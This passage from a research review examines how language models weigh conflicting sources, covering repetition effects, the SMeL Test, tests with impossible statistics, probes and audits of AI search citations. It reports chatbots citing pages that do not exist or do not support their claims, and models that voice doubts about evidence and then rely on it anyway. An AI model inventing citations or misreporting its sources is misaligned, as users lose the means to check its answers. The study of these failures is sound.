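| 10 | 0.2% | 79% |

Three independent users are enough to outweigh the registry, but no number of copies is.

Many real documents fall between these extremes because they share some of their errors. For estimates with normally distributed errors of equal size, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a standard formula. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ reports are worth

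$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two.

A model can also discount repeated evidence too much. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* points out that a second, imperfect report from the same source can still add some evidence. If two journalists read the same drug trial and describe the result in the same way, it is less likely that either misread it, though their agreement is not evidence that the trial was sound.

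### Repetition against a better source

Schuster and colleagues tested whether models make this distinction. They set one table from a government source against a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways. The last column shows how much each presentation shifted the average preference towards social media, compared with a single table from one user.

| How the social media claim appeared | Which side the models favoured | Average shift, in percentage points |
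|---|---|---|
| One table, credited to two users | Government | 6.2 |
| The same table twice, credited to the same user | Social media | 30.0 |
| The same table twice, credited to two users | Social media | 33.9 |

Showing the same user's table twice adds no evidence. The second copy's factor in Bayes' rule is exactly 1, however reliable the sources are, so the shift it caused is an error. Crediting the second copy to a different person increased the shift by only about four points. The models therefore responded mainly to the repetition of the text, and much less to the number of people credited with it. For Gemma 3 4B, repetition turned the 3.4-point preference for government into a preference of about 30 points for social media.

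Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect by nearly four-fifths. All these tests measured the probability of an immediate one-letter answer, whereas a model that reasoned first might detect that two tables were identical.

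People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A statement seems more accurate to people who have encountered it before. According to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), Griffin and colleagues found in 2023 that an OpenAI model, since withdrawn, also rated repeated claims as truer. The 2026 study tested several models in simulated social media settings and found that the effect varied between them.

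### Repetition, order and size with real web pages

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested the effect of repetition using GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contentious questions with 15,058 passages from the web. The passages did not include publishers or dates. Each of four models answered a question from stored knowledge and then received up to ten documents that opposed its answer, either different documents or paraphrases of a single one.

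Paraphrases changed 70% to 77% of answers, depending on the model, while different documents changed 63% to 68%. But when different documents did change an answer, it took fewer of them, an average of 1.3 to 1.5 compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. For Llama 3.1 70B, different documents were more persuasive when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more persuasive than different documents as the number grew.

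Naphade concludes that models confuse repetition with consensus, but part of the difference may have other causes. The automatic labelling rated three-quarters of the passages as weak, and one example of a "no" document, about the diamond industry, is just a bibliography entry. A set of different documents may therefore include several that contain little information, while a rewritten passage may be clearer than the original. Questions also had fewer than five documents per side on average, so the paraphrases may have had more chances to change an answer.

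Repetition mattered less when the context already contained one document on each side. Llama 3.1 70B then responded more to different documents than to paraphrases, though smaller models sometimes still favoured the paraphrases. Schuster and colleagues found a stronger effect, with models favouring the repeated claim even when an opposing document was present, but their models saw exact copies and had no stored knowledge of the facts to counter the repetition. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports signs that most models are sensitive to at least some kinds of dependence between sources.

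Document order had a modest effect in Naphade's tests. When the context contained one document supporting a model's original answer and one opposing it, models were more likely to keep that answer if the supporting document came first. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 3.5%.

Naphade also reports that larger models change their beliefs less in response to documents. Across ten Llama and Qwen models, the best-fitting curve for the average change in the probability of "yes" was

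$$y = 0.180\,x^{-0.097}$$

where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions. This is a gentle decline, from 0.18 for a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.12 for one with 70 billion, and model size accounted for less than half of the variation.

A separate comparison seems to show a much bigger effect, but its figures may greatly understate how much the documents affected Llama 3.1 70B. The reported changes, 0.0074 for Llama and 0.075 for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, nearly match the change in each model's average probability of "yes" over all the questions, where moves towards yes and moves towards no cancel out. Resistance also isn't always a fault, since a model with good stored knowledge should resist bad documents.

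Naphade asked the models to reason step by step after they had answered, which hardly changed their probabilities. This doesn't show what happens when a model reasons before it answers. Llama 3.1 70B was poor at identifying what had influenced it. When Naphade asked which document would change its answer most if removed, it was right on 26% of questions, compared with about 11% for guessing at random among about nine documents.

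### Real claims and rated publishers

Invented sources show which labels influence a model, but not how well it handles real web pages. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) built the CONFACT dataset from real claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged. They searched Google for each claim and kept the 611 for which GPT-4 found pages for and against the claim. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them. Many of the publishers have a credibility rating from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

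In one example, Iran's Mehr News Agency, which the rating site considers untrustworthy, reported that the footballer Paul Pogba had retired from the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The BBC reported that Pogba called the story fake and planned to take legal action.

Ge and colleagues gave three open models the most relevant passages, without any background on the publishers, and asked for a direct answer. Llama 3.1 got 71.4% right, Mistral 77.6% and Qwen 2 78.4%. All three scored below the 79.5% that a system would get by always saying no, since 486 of the 611 claims are false.

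Macro-F1 is a fairer measure than accuracy because it gives true and false claims equal weight. A model that always answered no would score 44 out of 100. Llama 3.1 scored 66 and Mistral 71, so the models could tell true claims from false ones to some extent. Having a model answer from each passage separately and then taking a majority vote raised accuracy to almost 80%, but macro-F1 was only about 46, which means the vote was nearly always no.

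These results show how models perform when they have to judge the evidence mainly from the text of the passages. They don't show whether the models would use the credibility ratings, though Ge and colleagues found that giving models information about the publishers helped in some setups. Stored knowledge may also have helped the models, since the claims are real and many had appeared in published fact-checks.

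People found the task hard too. The annotators gave a trustworthy rating to about 70% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable. Without background information, four language technology researchers were right only 49% of the time in a test on 20 claims, partly because they often answered "unsure".

### A weak sense of source quality

The consistent ranking in Schuster and colleagues' tests suggests that models have some sense of source quality. The sources were invented, so the models must have inferred the type of source from each name and shifted their answers accordingly. But that sense is weak, at least in open models that answer without reasoning, because showing the same text twice was enough to override it. Wan and colleagues' results suggest that relevance to the question can also outweigh signs of reliability, although their edits changed only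 how reliable a passage looked.

A model that strongly preferred official sources could still judge evidence badly. On the statin question, it would favour the page with the weaker evidence. None of these experiments varied the quality of the underlying study while keeping the publisher the same, so they don't show whether models can recognise better evidence when the publisher's name gives no clue.

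## Models that recognise bad evidence but still use it

A model that repeats a claim from a bad source may not have noticed that the source was bad, or may have noticed and used the claim anyway. A test that records only the final answer can't show which happened. Chiang and Lee's results hinted at the second failure, because the models they tested called Wikipedia more trustworthy than WordPress when asked, yet gave the publisher little weight when answering. Two later studies test more directly whether models act on what they can recognise.

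### From encyclopedia to fan fiction

*The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy Test; Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) uses documents that GPT-4o wrote in seven styles. These imitate, roughly from most to least trustworthy, Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, the forum Reddit, the anonymous and often satirical forum 4chan, a fan fiction site, and rambling, conspiratorial text from an "unknown" source. Each document has a matching source label, usually a web address.

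The documents describe invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. In one pair, an encyclopedia article gives an agency's annual budget as $11 billion. In the fan fiction version, a worried mother recalls reading that it was $9.5 billion.

The test has three tasks. In the first, the only document that answers the question comes from 4chan, fan fiction or the unknown source, and the model should reply "I don't know". In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different numbers, and the model should give the reliable one. In the third, the model writes a factual summary based on a reliable and an unreliable document, each containing a fact that the other lacks, and another model checks whether the summary includes the unreliable document's fact. In all three tasks, the context also includes unrelated web pages, and the prompt includes an instruction to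 judge the quality of the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

This table averages the published error rates over all the sources or pairs of sources in each task.

| Model | Ignoring a dubious source | Resolving a contradiction | Filtering a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 51.8% | 9.3% | 23.2% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 98.7% | 4.2% | 36.0% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 97.4% | 3.5% | 41.7% |
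| o3 (reasoning) | 99.7% | 5.4% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 20.3% | 40.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 93.4% | 19.7% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0% | 23.3% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.4% | 30.3% | 46.6% |

On the first task, every model had an error rate above 35% with every source. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but repeated 37% of the answers from 4chan and 71% of those from fan fiction.

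In Ahdritz and Kleiman's results, reasoning models have a clear advantage only for contradictions, although the paper concludes that they do better on all three tasks. On the first task, OpenAI's three reasoning models almost never answered "I don't know", and the small Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason before answering, did slightly better. o3 included the unreliable fact in its summaries more often than GPT-4o did.

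Model size had little effect. On contradictions, Gemma 3 made errors 30.0% of the time with 4 billion parameters and 23.3% with 27 billion, and about half of that improvement came from documents by the unknown source. Llama 3.3 70B made errors 32.3% of the time, no better than Llama 3.1 8B.

### What the models knew about the sources

Ahdritz and Kleiman report that all the models could correctly say which sources were better than others when asked separately, but they publish no figures for this. When a piece of fan fiction was the only document with an answer, o3 repeated that answer 99.8% of the time. In the contradiction task, where an encyclopedia article gave a different number, o3 got the answer wrong only 2.8% of the time. It must have been able to tell which document was more reliable, but it failed to reject the bad one when there was nothing better.

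The prompt may have contributed to this. Its instruction to discard "less trustworthy" sources is hard to apply when only one document is relevant. It also limited the model to giving the answer or writing "I don't know". A person asked for the budget of an agency that appears only in a short story might say "In the story, it's $9.5 billion", but the model couldn't add that qualification. Error rates near 100% probably overstate how credulous these models would be in an ordinary conversation.

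The summary task leaves more room for caution, but models still failed it. While planning a summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that a fan fiction document was creative writing, not a factual source, and should be used only if another document backed it up. No other document did, but its draft mentioned grants for local projects, a detail found only in the fan fiction, and its final summary named the invented programme. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe this as a common pattern, in which the model gradually loses track of its own warning.

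The scoring for summaries is strict about Reddit, though. Reddit accounts for much of the error in the last column of the table, with rates of 57% to 91% for the models listed there. Ahdritz and Kleiman class Reddit as potentially trustworthy, and most models trusted it more than the other unreliable sources in the contradiction task. Under the scoring rule, a summary that included a plausible detail from Reddit would fail even if it attributed the detail to Reddit users.

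Because GPT-4o wrote the documents, Ahdritz and Kleiman also ran the contradiction task on 413 pairs of real news articles, each made up of a Reuters report and an article on the same subject from an unreliable site. They inserted a trivial conflicting detail into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Error rates rose to 43.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, 28.8% for GPT-4o and 24.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

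Most of Gemini's errors were refusals. It answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, which counts as an error, and gave a wrong answer in only about 2% of cases. When asked to explain one of these refusals, it said that Reuters was the more trustworthy source, but it still wouldn't choose between a yellow shirt and a pink one. Gemini failed to use its judgement about the sources, though refusing to answer is much safer than repeating the bad source.

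The order of the sources also affected some models, as it did in the experiments on conflicting documents. Llama 3.3 70B trusted the first source more, while GPT-4o often favoured the last. But both models made errors in either order, so position can't explain all their mistakes.

### Impossible numbers in a group chat

In the SMeL Test, a label or style identifies the bad source. Other evidence can be recognised as bad only from its content, such as a respectable-looking analysis with impossible numbers. Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested this kind of evidence in *Trust, but Don't Verify* by keeping the source and its method the same and changing only the reported statistics.

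The models act as an assistant in a workplace chat. In one scenario, an investment firm wants to know a company's customer retention rate. A senior partner guesses a figure, a colleague passes on one from a bank and another from one of the company's customers, and an in-house analyst reports the result of a model. The assistant has to reply with a single number and a short explanation. The other scenarios concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

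Pradhan and Goley wrote the analyst's message in six versions. These are the ones for customer retention, with the analyst's figure at 49%.

| Version | What the analyst reports |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | A figure from "my churn model" |
| Sound method, no statistics | 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts, with a correction for testing several groups |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 52% |
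| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 48.97% to 49.03% and a tiny p-value |
| Unsuitable method, no statistics | Technical jargon that doesn't fit the task |
| Unsuitable method, with statistics | The same jargon, with a measure of how well the model fits |

A confidence interval shows how precisely a sample pins down a figure. For 49% of 2,400 accounts, the usual formula puts the 95% interval at

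$$0.49 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{2400}} \approx 0.49 \pm 0.02$$

or about 47% to 51%. An interval only 0.03 points either side would take more than 10 million accounts.

The flaws in the other scenarios take more specialist knowledge to spot. The advertising test covers 14 regions, half of which saw the adverts. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven regions from 14, so the p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if the adverts did nothing) can't be lower than 1 in 3,432, or about 0.0003, yet the analyst reports 0.00003 or 0.00008. In the disease scenario, the analyst claims a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater samples and clinical data, but errors in the two measurements limit it to about 0.75.

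The main comparison covers six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the open models Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think.

### The Source Preference Index

To measure how much the analyst influenced an estimate, Pradhan and Goley use the Source Preference Index:

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the analyst's figure and $c$ is the average of the other sources' figures. An index of 0 means the model's estimate matched that average, and 1 means it matched the analyst's figure.

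In one conversation, the other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst claimed 49%, with the impossible interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval seemed unrealistically precise and that something was off. It then decided to give the analyst significant weight anyway and settled on an estimate of around 52% to 55%. Taking the midpoint, 53.5%, the index is

$$\frac{53.5 - 82}{49 - 82} = \frac{-28.5}{-33} \approx 0.86$$

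So the model moved 86% of the way from the others' average to the analyst's figure.

A high index can be reasonable, because the analyst is the only person in the chat who describes a detailed method, and data on 2,400 accounts should outweigh a partner's hunch. A high index is a problem only if it doesn't fall when the evidence gets worse. The most useful comparison is between impossible statistics and no statistics, because an interval that can't be right shouldn't add to the analyst's credibility.

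### Flaws that models find alone and miss in company

Pradhan and Goley first showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked it to review the claim for statistical issues. All six models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw. In the retention scenario, the models found the impossible interval 95% to 100% of the time. In the disease scenario, five models found the impossible correlation 75% to 97% of the time, but GPT-5.4 found it 20% of the time. In the advertising scenario, no model found the flaw more than 23% of the time.

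In the chat, the same flaws made little difference on average. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, Opus 4.5's index was 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. For GPT-5.4, which had the largest gap, the figures were 0.58 and 0.48. Adding valid statistics to a description of the method increased the analyst's influence, and adding impossible ones increased it about 74% as much. The models gave claims backed by unsuitable methods little more weight than bare claims, so they did respond to whether the method sounded right for the job.

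The 74% is an average over all three scenarios, and it hides large differences between them. Pradhan and Goley also measured each source's share of influence by recording how far the model's estimate moved when that source switched between a high and a low figure. If all four sources had equal influence, each would have a share of 25%. This measure averages over chats with different patterns of agreement, so it is less controlled than the index, but they report it separately for each scenario. The analyst's shares for customer retention were:

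| Model | Method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 35% | 65% | 51% |

The impossible interval was the easiest flaw to find, and half the models acted on what they could detect. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 correctly gave the analyst almost no extra influence for it. The other three models gave a little over half as much extra influence as they did for a valid interval.

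For advertising, the analyst influenced every model at least as much with impossible statistics as with valid ones. But the models rarely found that flaw even when they were looking for it, so they mostly failed to recognise the bad evidence, rather than recognising it and using it anyway.

The disease scenario provides the best evidence that models use figures they can recognise as bad. Five of the six models usually identified the impossible correlation when shown it on its own, yet all six gave the analyst more influence with the impossible figure (0.97) than with the valid one (0.71). The detection rates may somewhat overstate the models' ability, because a reviewer who criticises everything will sometimes raise the right objection. Even so, a model that had applied that objection in the chat would not have given the impossible figure more weight.

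One possible explanation is anchoring, in which a precise number shifts an estimate towards it even if the model doesn't find its source credible. To rule this out, Pradhan and Goley asked the models to name the source they would rely on most, without giving an estimate. When the analyst's message contained impossible statistics, the models chose the analyst 76% to 100% of the time across the three scenarios, compared with 7% to 36% for a bare claim. Results were again more mixed in the retention scenario, where Opus chose the analyst 94% of the time when the message contained no statistics but only 52% when it contained the impossible interval.

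### Doubts that don't change the answer

In the chat, Sonnet questioned the retention interval in 29% of its reasoning traces, Haiku in 24% and Opus in 15%. When they questioned it, Sonnet still endorsed the analyst in 48% of traces and Haiku in 77%. In the other two scenarios, no model questioned the statistics in more than about 6% of its traces. GPT-5.4 isn't included because OpenAI doesn't reveal its full reasoning.

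Some of these endorsements are defensible. In an advertising case, Sonnet called the statistics suspicious but still described the analyst's experiment as the strongest approach, and noted that the true uncertainty might be larger than stated. A careful human reader might say the same. Other traces are contradictory. In a disease case, Opus wrote that the correlation of 0.97 could be a sign of overfitting (a model fitting its own data too closely), then cited it as a reason to trust the analyst. OLMo flagged possible p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives an impressive result) but adopted the analyst's exact figure.

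Another model classified the traces, and it wasn't very reliable at spotting doubts. In a sample of 100, it found 21 traces that questioned a statistic and a human found 24, but they agreed on only 13. The percentages are therefore rough, but this doesn't affect the individual examples.

Pradhan and Goley also ran Qwen and the three Claude models with reasoning switched off, and valid and impossible statistics again had similar effects, so reasoning neither caused the problem nor fixed it in these models. They also tested OLMo after each of four stages of post-training. The gap in the index between sound and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 after the first stage to 0.61 after the last, while the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. The weakness was therefore present after the first stage, and later stages did little to repair it. The researchers did not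 test the base model, so the results don't show how much of the weakness came from pretraining and how much from the first stage.

### Looking for the judgement inside the model

Pradhan and Goley used probes to test what Qwen and OLMo represent about the analyst's message. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property of a text from the numbers inside a model as it processes that text. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so that it couldn't succeed by learning the wording of a single example. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

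Probes for whether the method suited the task scored 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo, but probes for whether the statistics were possible scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. The statistics probes scored 0.87 and 0.88 when the models read the analyst's message alone. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models detect invalid statistics in isolation and that the chat suppresses this signal.

The probe results don't fully support that conclusion. The scoring for messages read alone gives a perfect score to a probe that is always wrong. For instance, a probe trained on disease claims put every pair of valid and impossible retention claims in the wrong order. This shows that the model represents the two kinds of claim differently, but not that it has a general signal for impossible numbers. A probe trained and tested only on retention chats scored 0.995 for OLMo, so information that distinguishes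 the two intervals was still present in the chat, although the probe may just have detected the extra digits in "48.97–49.03%".

A second technique, causal tracing, tests which parts of a text affect the answer. The researchers disrupted Qwen's estimate by adding random noise to its internal representation of the analyst's message. They then restored the original values one layer at a time to see where the estimate recovered. The analyst's description of the method and statistics had a strong effect in the earlier layers, and the pattern was nearly the same whether the statistics were valid or impossible. The effect almost disappeared when most of the other sources agreed with the analyst.

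Qwen seems to respond to whether an analysis sounds competent, without checking the arithmetic. This fits the behavioural results better than the idea that the model detects the fabrication and then uses it anyway. But the tracing required the model to give its estimate immediately, so it shows only what happens before reasoning and doesn't show how a model discards a doubt it has written down.

### Telling the model to check

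Pradhan and Goley tested whether three additions to the prompt would make models act on flaws they can find when asked. The first told the model to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically, which had little effect when the statistics were impossible. The second told it to check that each source's statistics were consistent and to flag any that weren't. Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and OLMo then trusted the analyst less, but by about the same amount whether the statistics were valid or not. Opus was more selective, and its index fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and 0.05 for valid ones.

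The third prompt was a checklist covering the kinds of flaw in the experiment. Its instructions included comparing the width of a confidence interval with the sample size and giving less weight to any source that failed a check. This is unrealistically generous, because nobody writing such a prompt would know the flaw in advance. The table shows the index before and after.

| Model | Valid, normal prompt | Valid, checklist | Impossible, normal prompt | Impossible, checklist |
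|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

In the first three models, the checklist lowered trust in valid evidence as well as in impossible evidence. Sonnet discounted good analyses so heavily that it wouldn't be much use as an assistant. Qwen and OLMo trusted both kinds of evidence more. Pradhan and Goley describe the overall result as blanket scepticism instead of selective judgement.

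The checklist made the models more selective, though it didn't restore sound judgement. The gap between their trust in valid statistics and their trust in impossible ones widened in all six models, from at most 0.10 to between 0.11 and 0.28. GPT-5.4's trust in valid evidence fell by only 0.04, while its trust in impossible evidence fell by 0.22.

Very small models can also be swayed by sources they have been told are unreliable. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models with about 2 billion parameters four-option questions and a suggested answer from a predictor of stated accuracy. A predictor that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so its suggestion should make no difference, and a suggestion from one that is never right should count against that option. The models moved towards the suggested option in both cases. Explicit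 warnings not to trust a quoted source reduced its influence but did not remove it.

### Newer models

Newer versions have replaced many of the models in these studies, and a more recent test suggests that the gap has closed in some systems but not others. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on invented scenarios in which two observers give conflicting reports. Each scenario states how often each observer has been right before. The researchers ask a model, in separate conversations, which observer has the better record and which report it supports. They then swap the two records and ask again. If the records alone determined the model's choice, the swap would change its answer every time, an effect of 100 percentage points.

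| Model | Identifies the more reliable observer | Effect of swapping the records, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 |

All six models can identify the more reliable observer, but they range from never using this information to always following it. A middling score can be reasonable, because the disputed cases have no single right answer and other evidence can matter too. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded strongly to whether reports were independent, with effects of 70 and 55 points. An effect of zero for reliability is harder to defend, since a source's record is always relevant in an unsettled dispute.

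*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) also found differences between model families. Its prompts attributed wrong answers to a source and included a figure for the source's reliability. A Gemma model adopted 1.3% of the wrong answers when the source was described as 20% reliable and 58.6% when it was described as 90% reliable. A Qwen model adopted between 26% and 28% regardless of the stated reliability.

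Prompting worked better in the scenarios of Zhang, Jiang and Lu than it had in the workplace chats. Restating the facts made two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models more sensitive to the observers' records. Adding a principle for weighing the evidence increased the effect of a swap by a further 39 and 47 points over an organised record of the same evidence alone. The models remained 100% accurate when a trusted record settled the matter. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no comparable change. Prompts may have helped more here because the scenarios state each observer's record, so a model only has to apply it, whereas recognising an impossible confidence interval requires a calculation.

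## Source quality in AI search and chatbot answers

In the experiments on conflicting documents, researchers chose what the model would read. A chatbot with web search has to find the pages itself, decide which to rely on, and show the user where its claims came from. The search may return only poor pages, or the model may rely on poor pages when the search also returned good ones. The answer may also cite a page that does not support the claim or does not exist.

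A chatbot's answer can fail on source quality, through poor search results or poor selection from them, or on citation, through unsupported claims or references to invented pages. Citation failures can occur even when the answer is right. Many audits count several of these faults together, so a high failure rate doesn't by itself show that a chatbot relies on bad sources.

### A joke used as evidence

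*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and members including the BBC, describes a case in which Google's Gemini presented satire as factual reporting. On 4 June 2025, a tester at the French public broadcaster Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and told it to use Radio France's material. Gemini replied that, according to Radio France, Musk allegedly had. Its evidence was a lewd joke from a satirical radio segment.

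The search found a relevant page from a reputable publisher. The clearest failure was in selection, because Gemini either failed to identify the segment as comedy or used it anyway. The search may also have failed to return a serious report on the subject, but outsiders can't see what else it found. A list of trusted publishers would not have prevented the error, since Radio France would be on it.

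Gemini also linked the claim to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information in the answer. A reader who checked the link would not have discovered the joke.

### Missing pages and unsupported claims

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether AI search tools could trace a passage to the article it came from, and published the results in Columbia Journalism Review as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025). The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The eight tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini, Grok-2 and a test version of Grok-3.

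ChatGPT Search answered all 200 queries, but only 28% of its answers were completely right and 57% were completely wrong, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Perplexity had the lowest failure rate, at 37%. The tools invented some links and sent users to copies of articles on other sites.

This test measures citation, not whether the tools can answer a factual question or choose between better and worse evidence. It also can't show that ordinary search is better, because the researchers used only excerpts that Google could match to the original article within its first three results.

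In the broader EBU and BBC study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated 2,709 answers to news questions. The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity produced the answers in late May and early June 2025. The journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer, according to the German broadcaster DW (2025), which took part in the study. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers.

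Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. These were claims that the cited page didn't support, answers with no sources, and false or uncheckable statements about where information came from. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity, so it accounted for more than half of the answers with such problems.

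The 31% figure mostly reflects citation problems, though some cases, such as the Radio France joke, also involve poor choice of sources. The study can't show how well the assistants choose sources in ordinary use, because each prompt told them to use the testing broadcaster's material where possible. Among answers tested by the BBC alone, the share with any significant problem fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37%. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

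In an audit, the research organisation Just Facts asked the paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude 100 questions each, designed to draw them into false political claims. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude i Grok przyłapane na zmyślaniu*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that the chatbots cited 419 sources. Of these, 104 pages did not exist and 77 did not support the claims they were cited for. Just Facts accepted 46% of the citations as valid.

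The answers were much better than the citations. Each chatbot answered between 73% and 94% of the questions correctly, whether the false claim came from the left or the right. A bad citation therefore doesn't reliably mean that the answer is wrong, but it leaves the user without a way to check it. The missing pages suggest that a model wrote some addresses from stored knowledge, since a search normally returns pages that exist. Some pages may instead have moved or disappeared.

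### Audits that rate the answers

Two widely reported figures from 2026 provide little information about sources. The first comes from *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), a health audit in *BMJ Open*. Tiller and colleagues tested the free versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025, 14 months before publication. They asked each chatbot 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

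Experts rated 49.6% of chatbots' answers to health questions as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). But Tiller and colleagues designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or harmful advice, so these rates may not apply to ordinary health questions. The ratings also don't show whether an error came from an unreliable web page, a misread page or the model's stored knowledge.

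Researchers at Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on various news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. On questions about elections, 90% of the answers failed, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). An answer failed if it had a problem with accuracy, bias or choice of sources, so the failure rate doesn't measure accuracy or source quality alone. The Next Web presents a May 2026 study of the same four chatbots as a sign that the Tow Center's figures haven't improved, but the Tow Center tested whether chatbots could identify an article, which is a different task from answering news questions.

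### How good the cited pages are

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates the cited pages instead of the answers. The researchers put 100 questions, ranging from fact-checking and contested issues to shopping, to 12 systems and collected 3,996 sources. The systems include three search tools built for AI programs (Exa, Tavily and Gensee) and ordinary Google search, represented by its top five results.

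Each page gets a score from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. Three concern its content: relevance to the question, factual accuracy and neutrality. The others are freshness, clear ownership, an accountable author, the reputation of the website, and a readable layout. If $C$ is the sum of the three content scores and $M$ is the sum of the other five, the overall score is

$$S = 20 \times \frac{1.5\,C + M}{9.5}$$

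which gives a maximum of 100 and a minimum of 20.

The last column of this table averages only the published scores for accuracy, neutrality, ownership, author and reputation. It leaves out relevance, freshness and layout because they are useful to readers but are weak evidence of whether a page is credible.

| System | Overall score, out of 100 | Average on the five reliability criteria, out of 5 |
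|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | 4.66 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 83.4 | 4.22 |
| Gensee | 81.8 | 4.07 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 4.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3 | 4.10 |
| Exa | 80.1 | 4.16 |
| Google search | 79.9 | 4.05 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.4 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.0 | 4.03 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 78.5 | 3.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.3 | 4.03 |
| Tavily | 78.3 | 4.02 |

GPT-5 cited clearly better pages than Google's top results. Most other systems scored close to Google, and five scored below it. Gensee ranked third because of its high relevance score, but sixth on the reliability criteria. One of the paper's researchers works for the company that makes Gensee.

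A language model, Qwen-Plus, scored the pages. Jin and colleagues compared its scores with those of two graduate students on 45 pages and report that it stayed within half a point of them on every criterion, but their own figures show average errors of 0.56 for relevance and 0.91 for freshness. Random errors should largely cancel out over about 330 pages per system, but a consistent bias, for example towards famous websites, would not.

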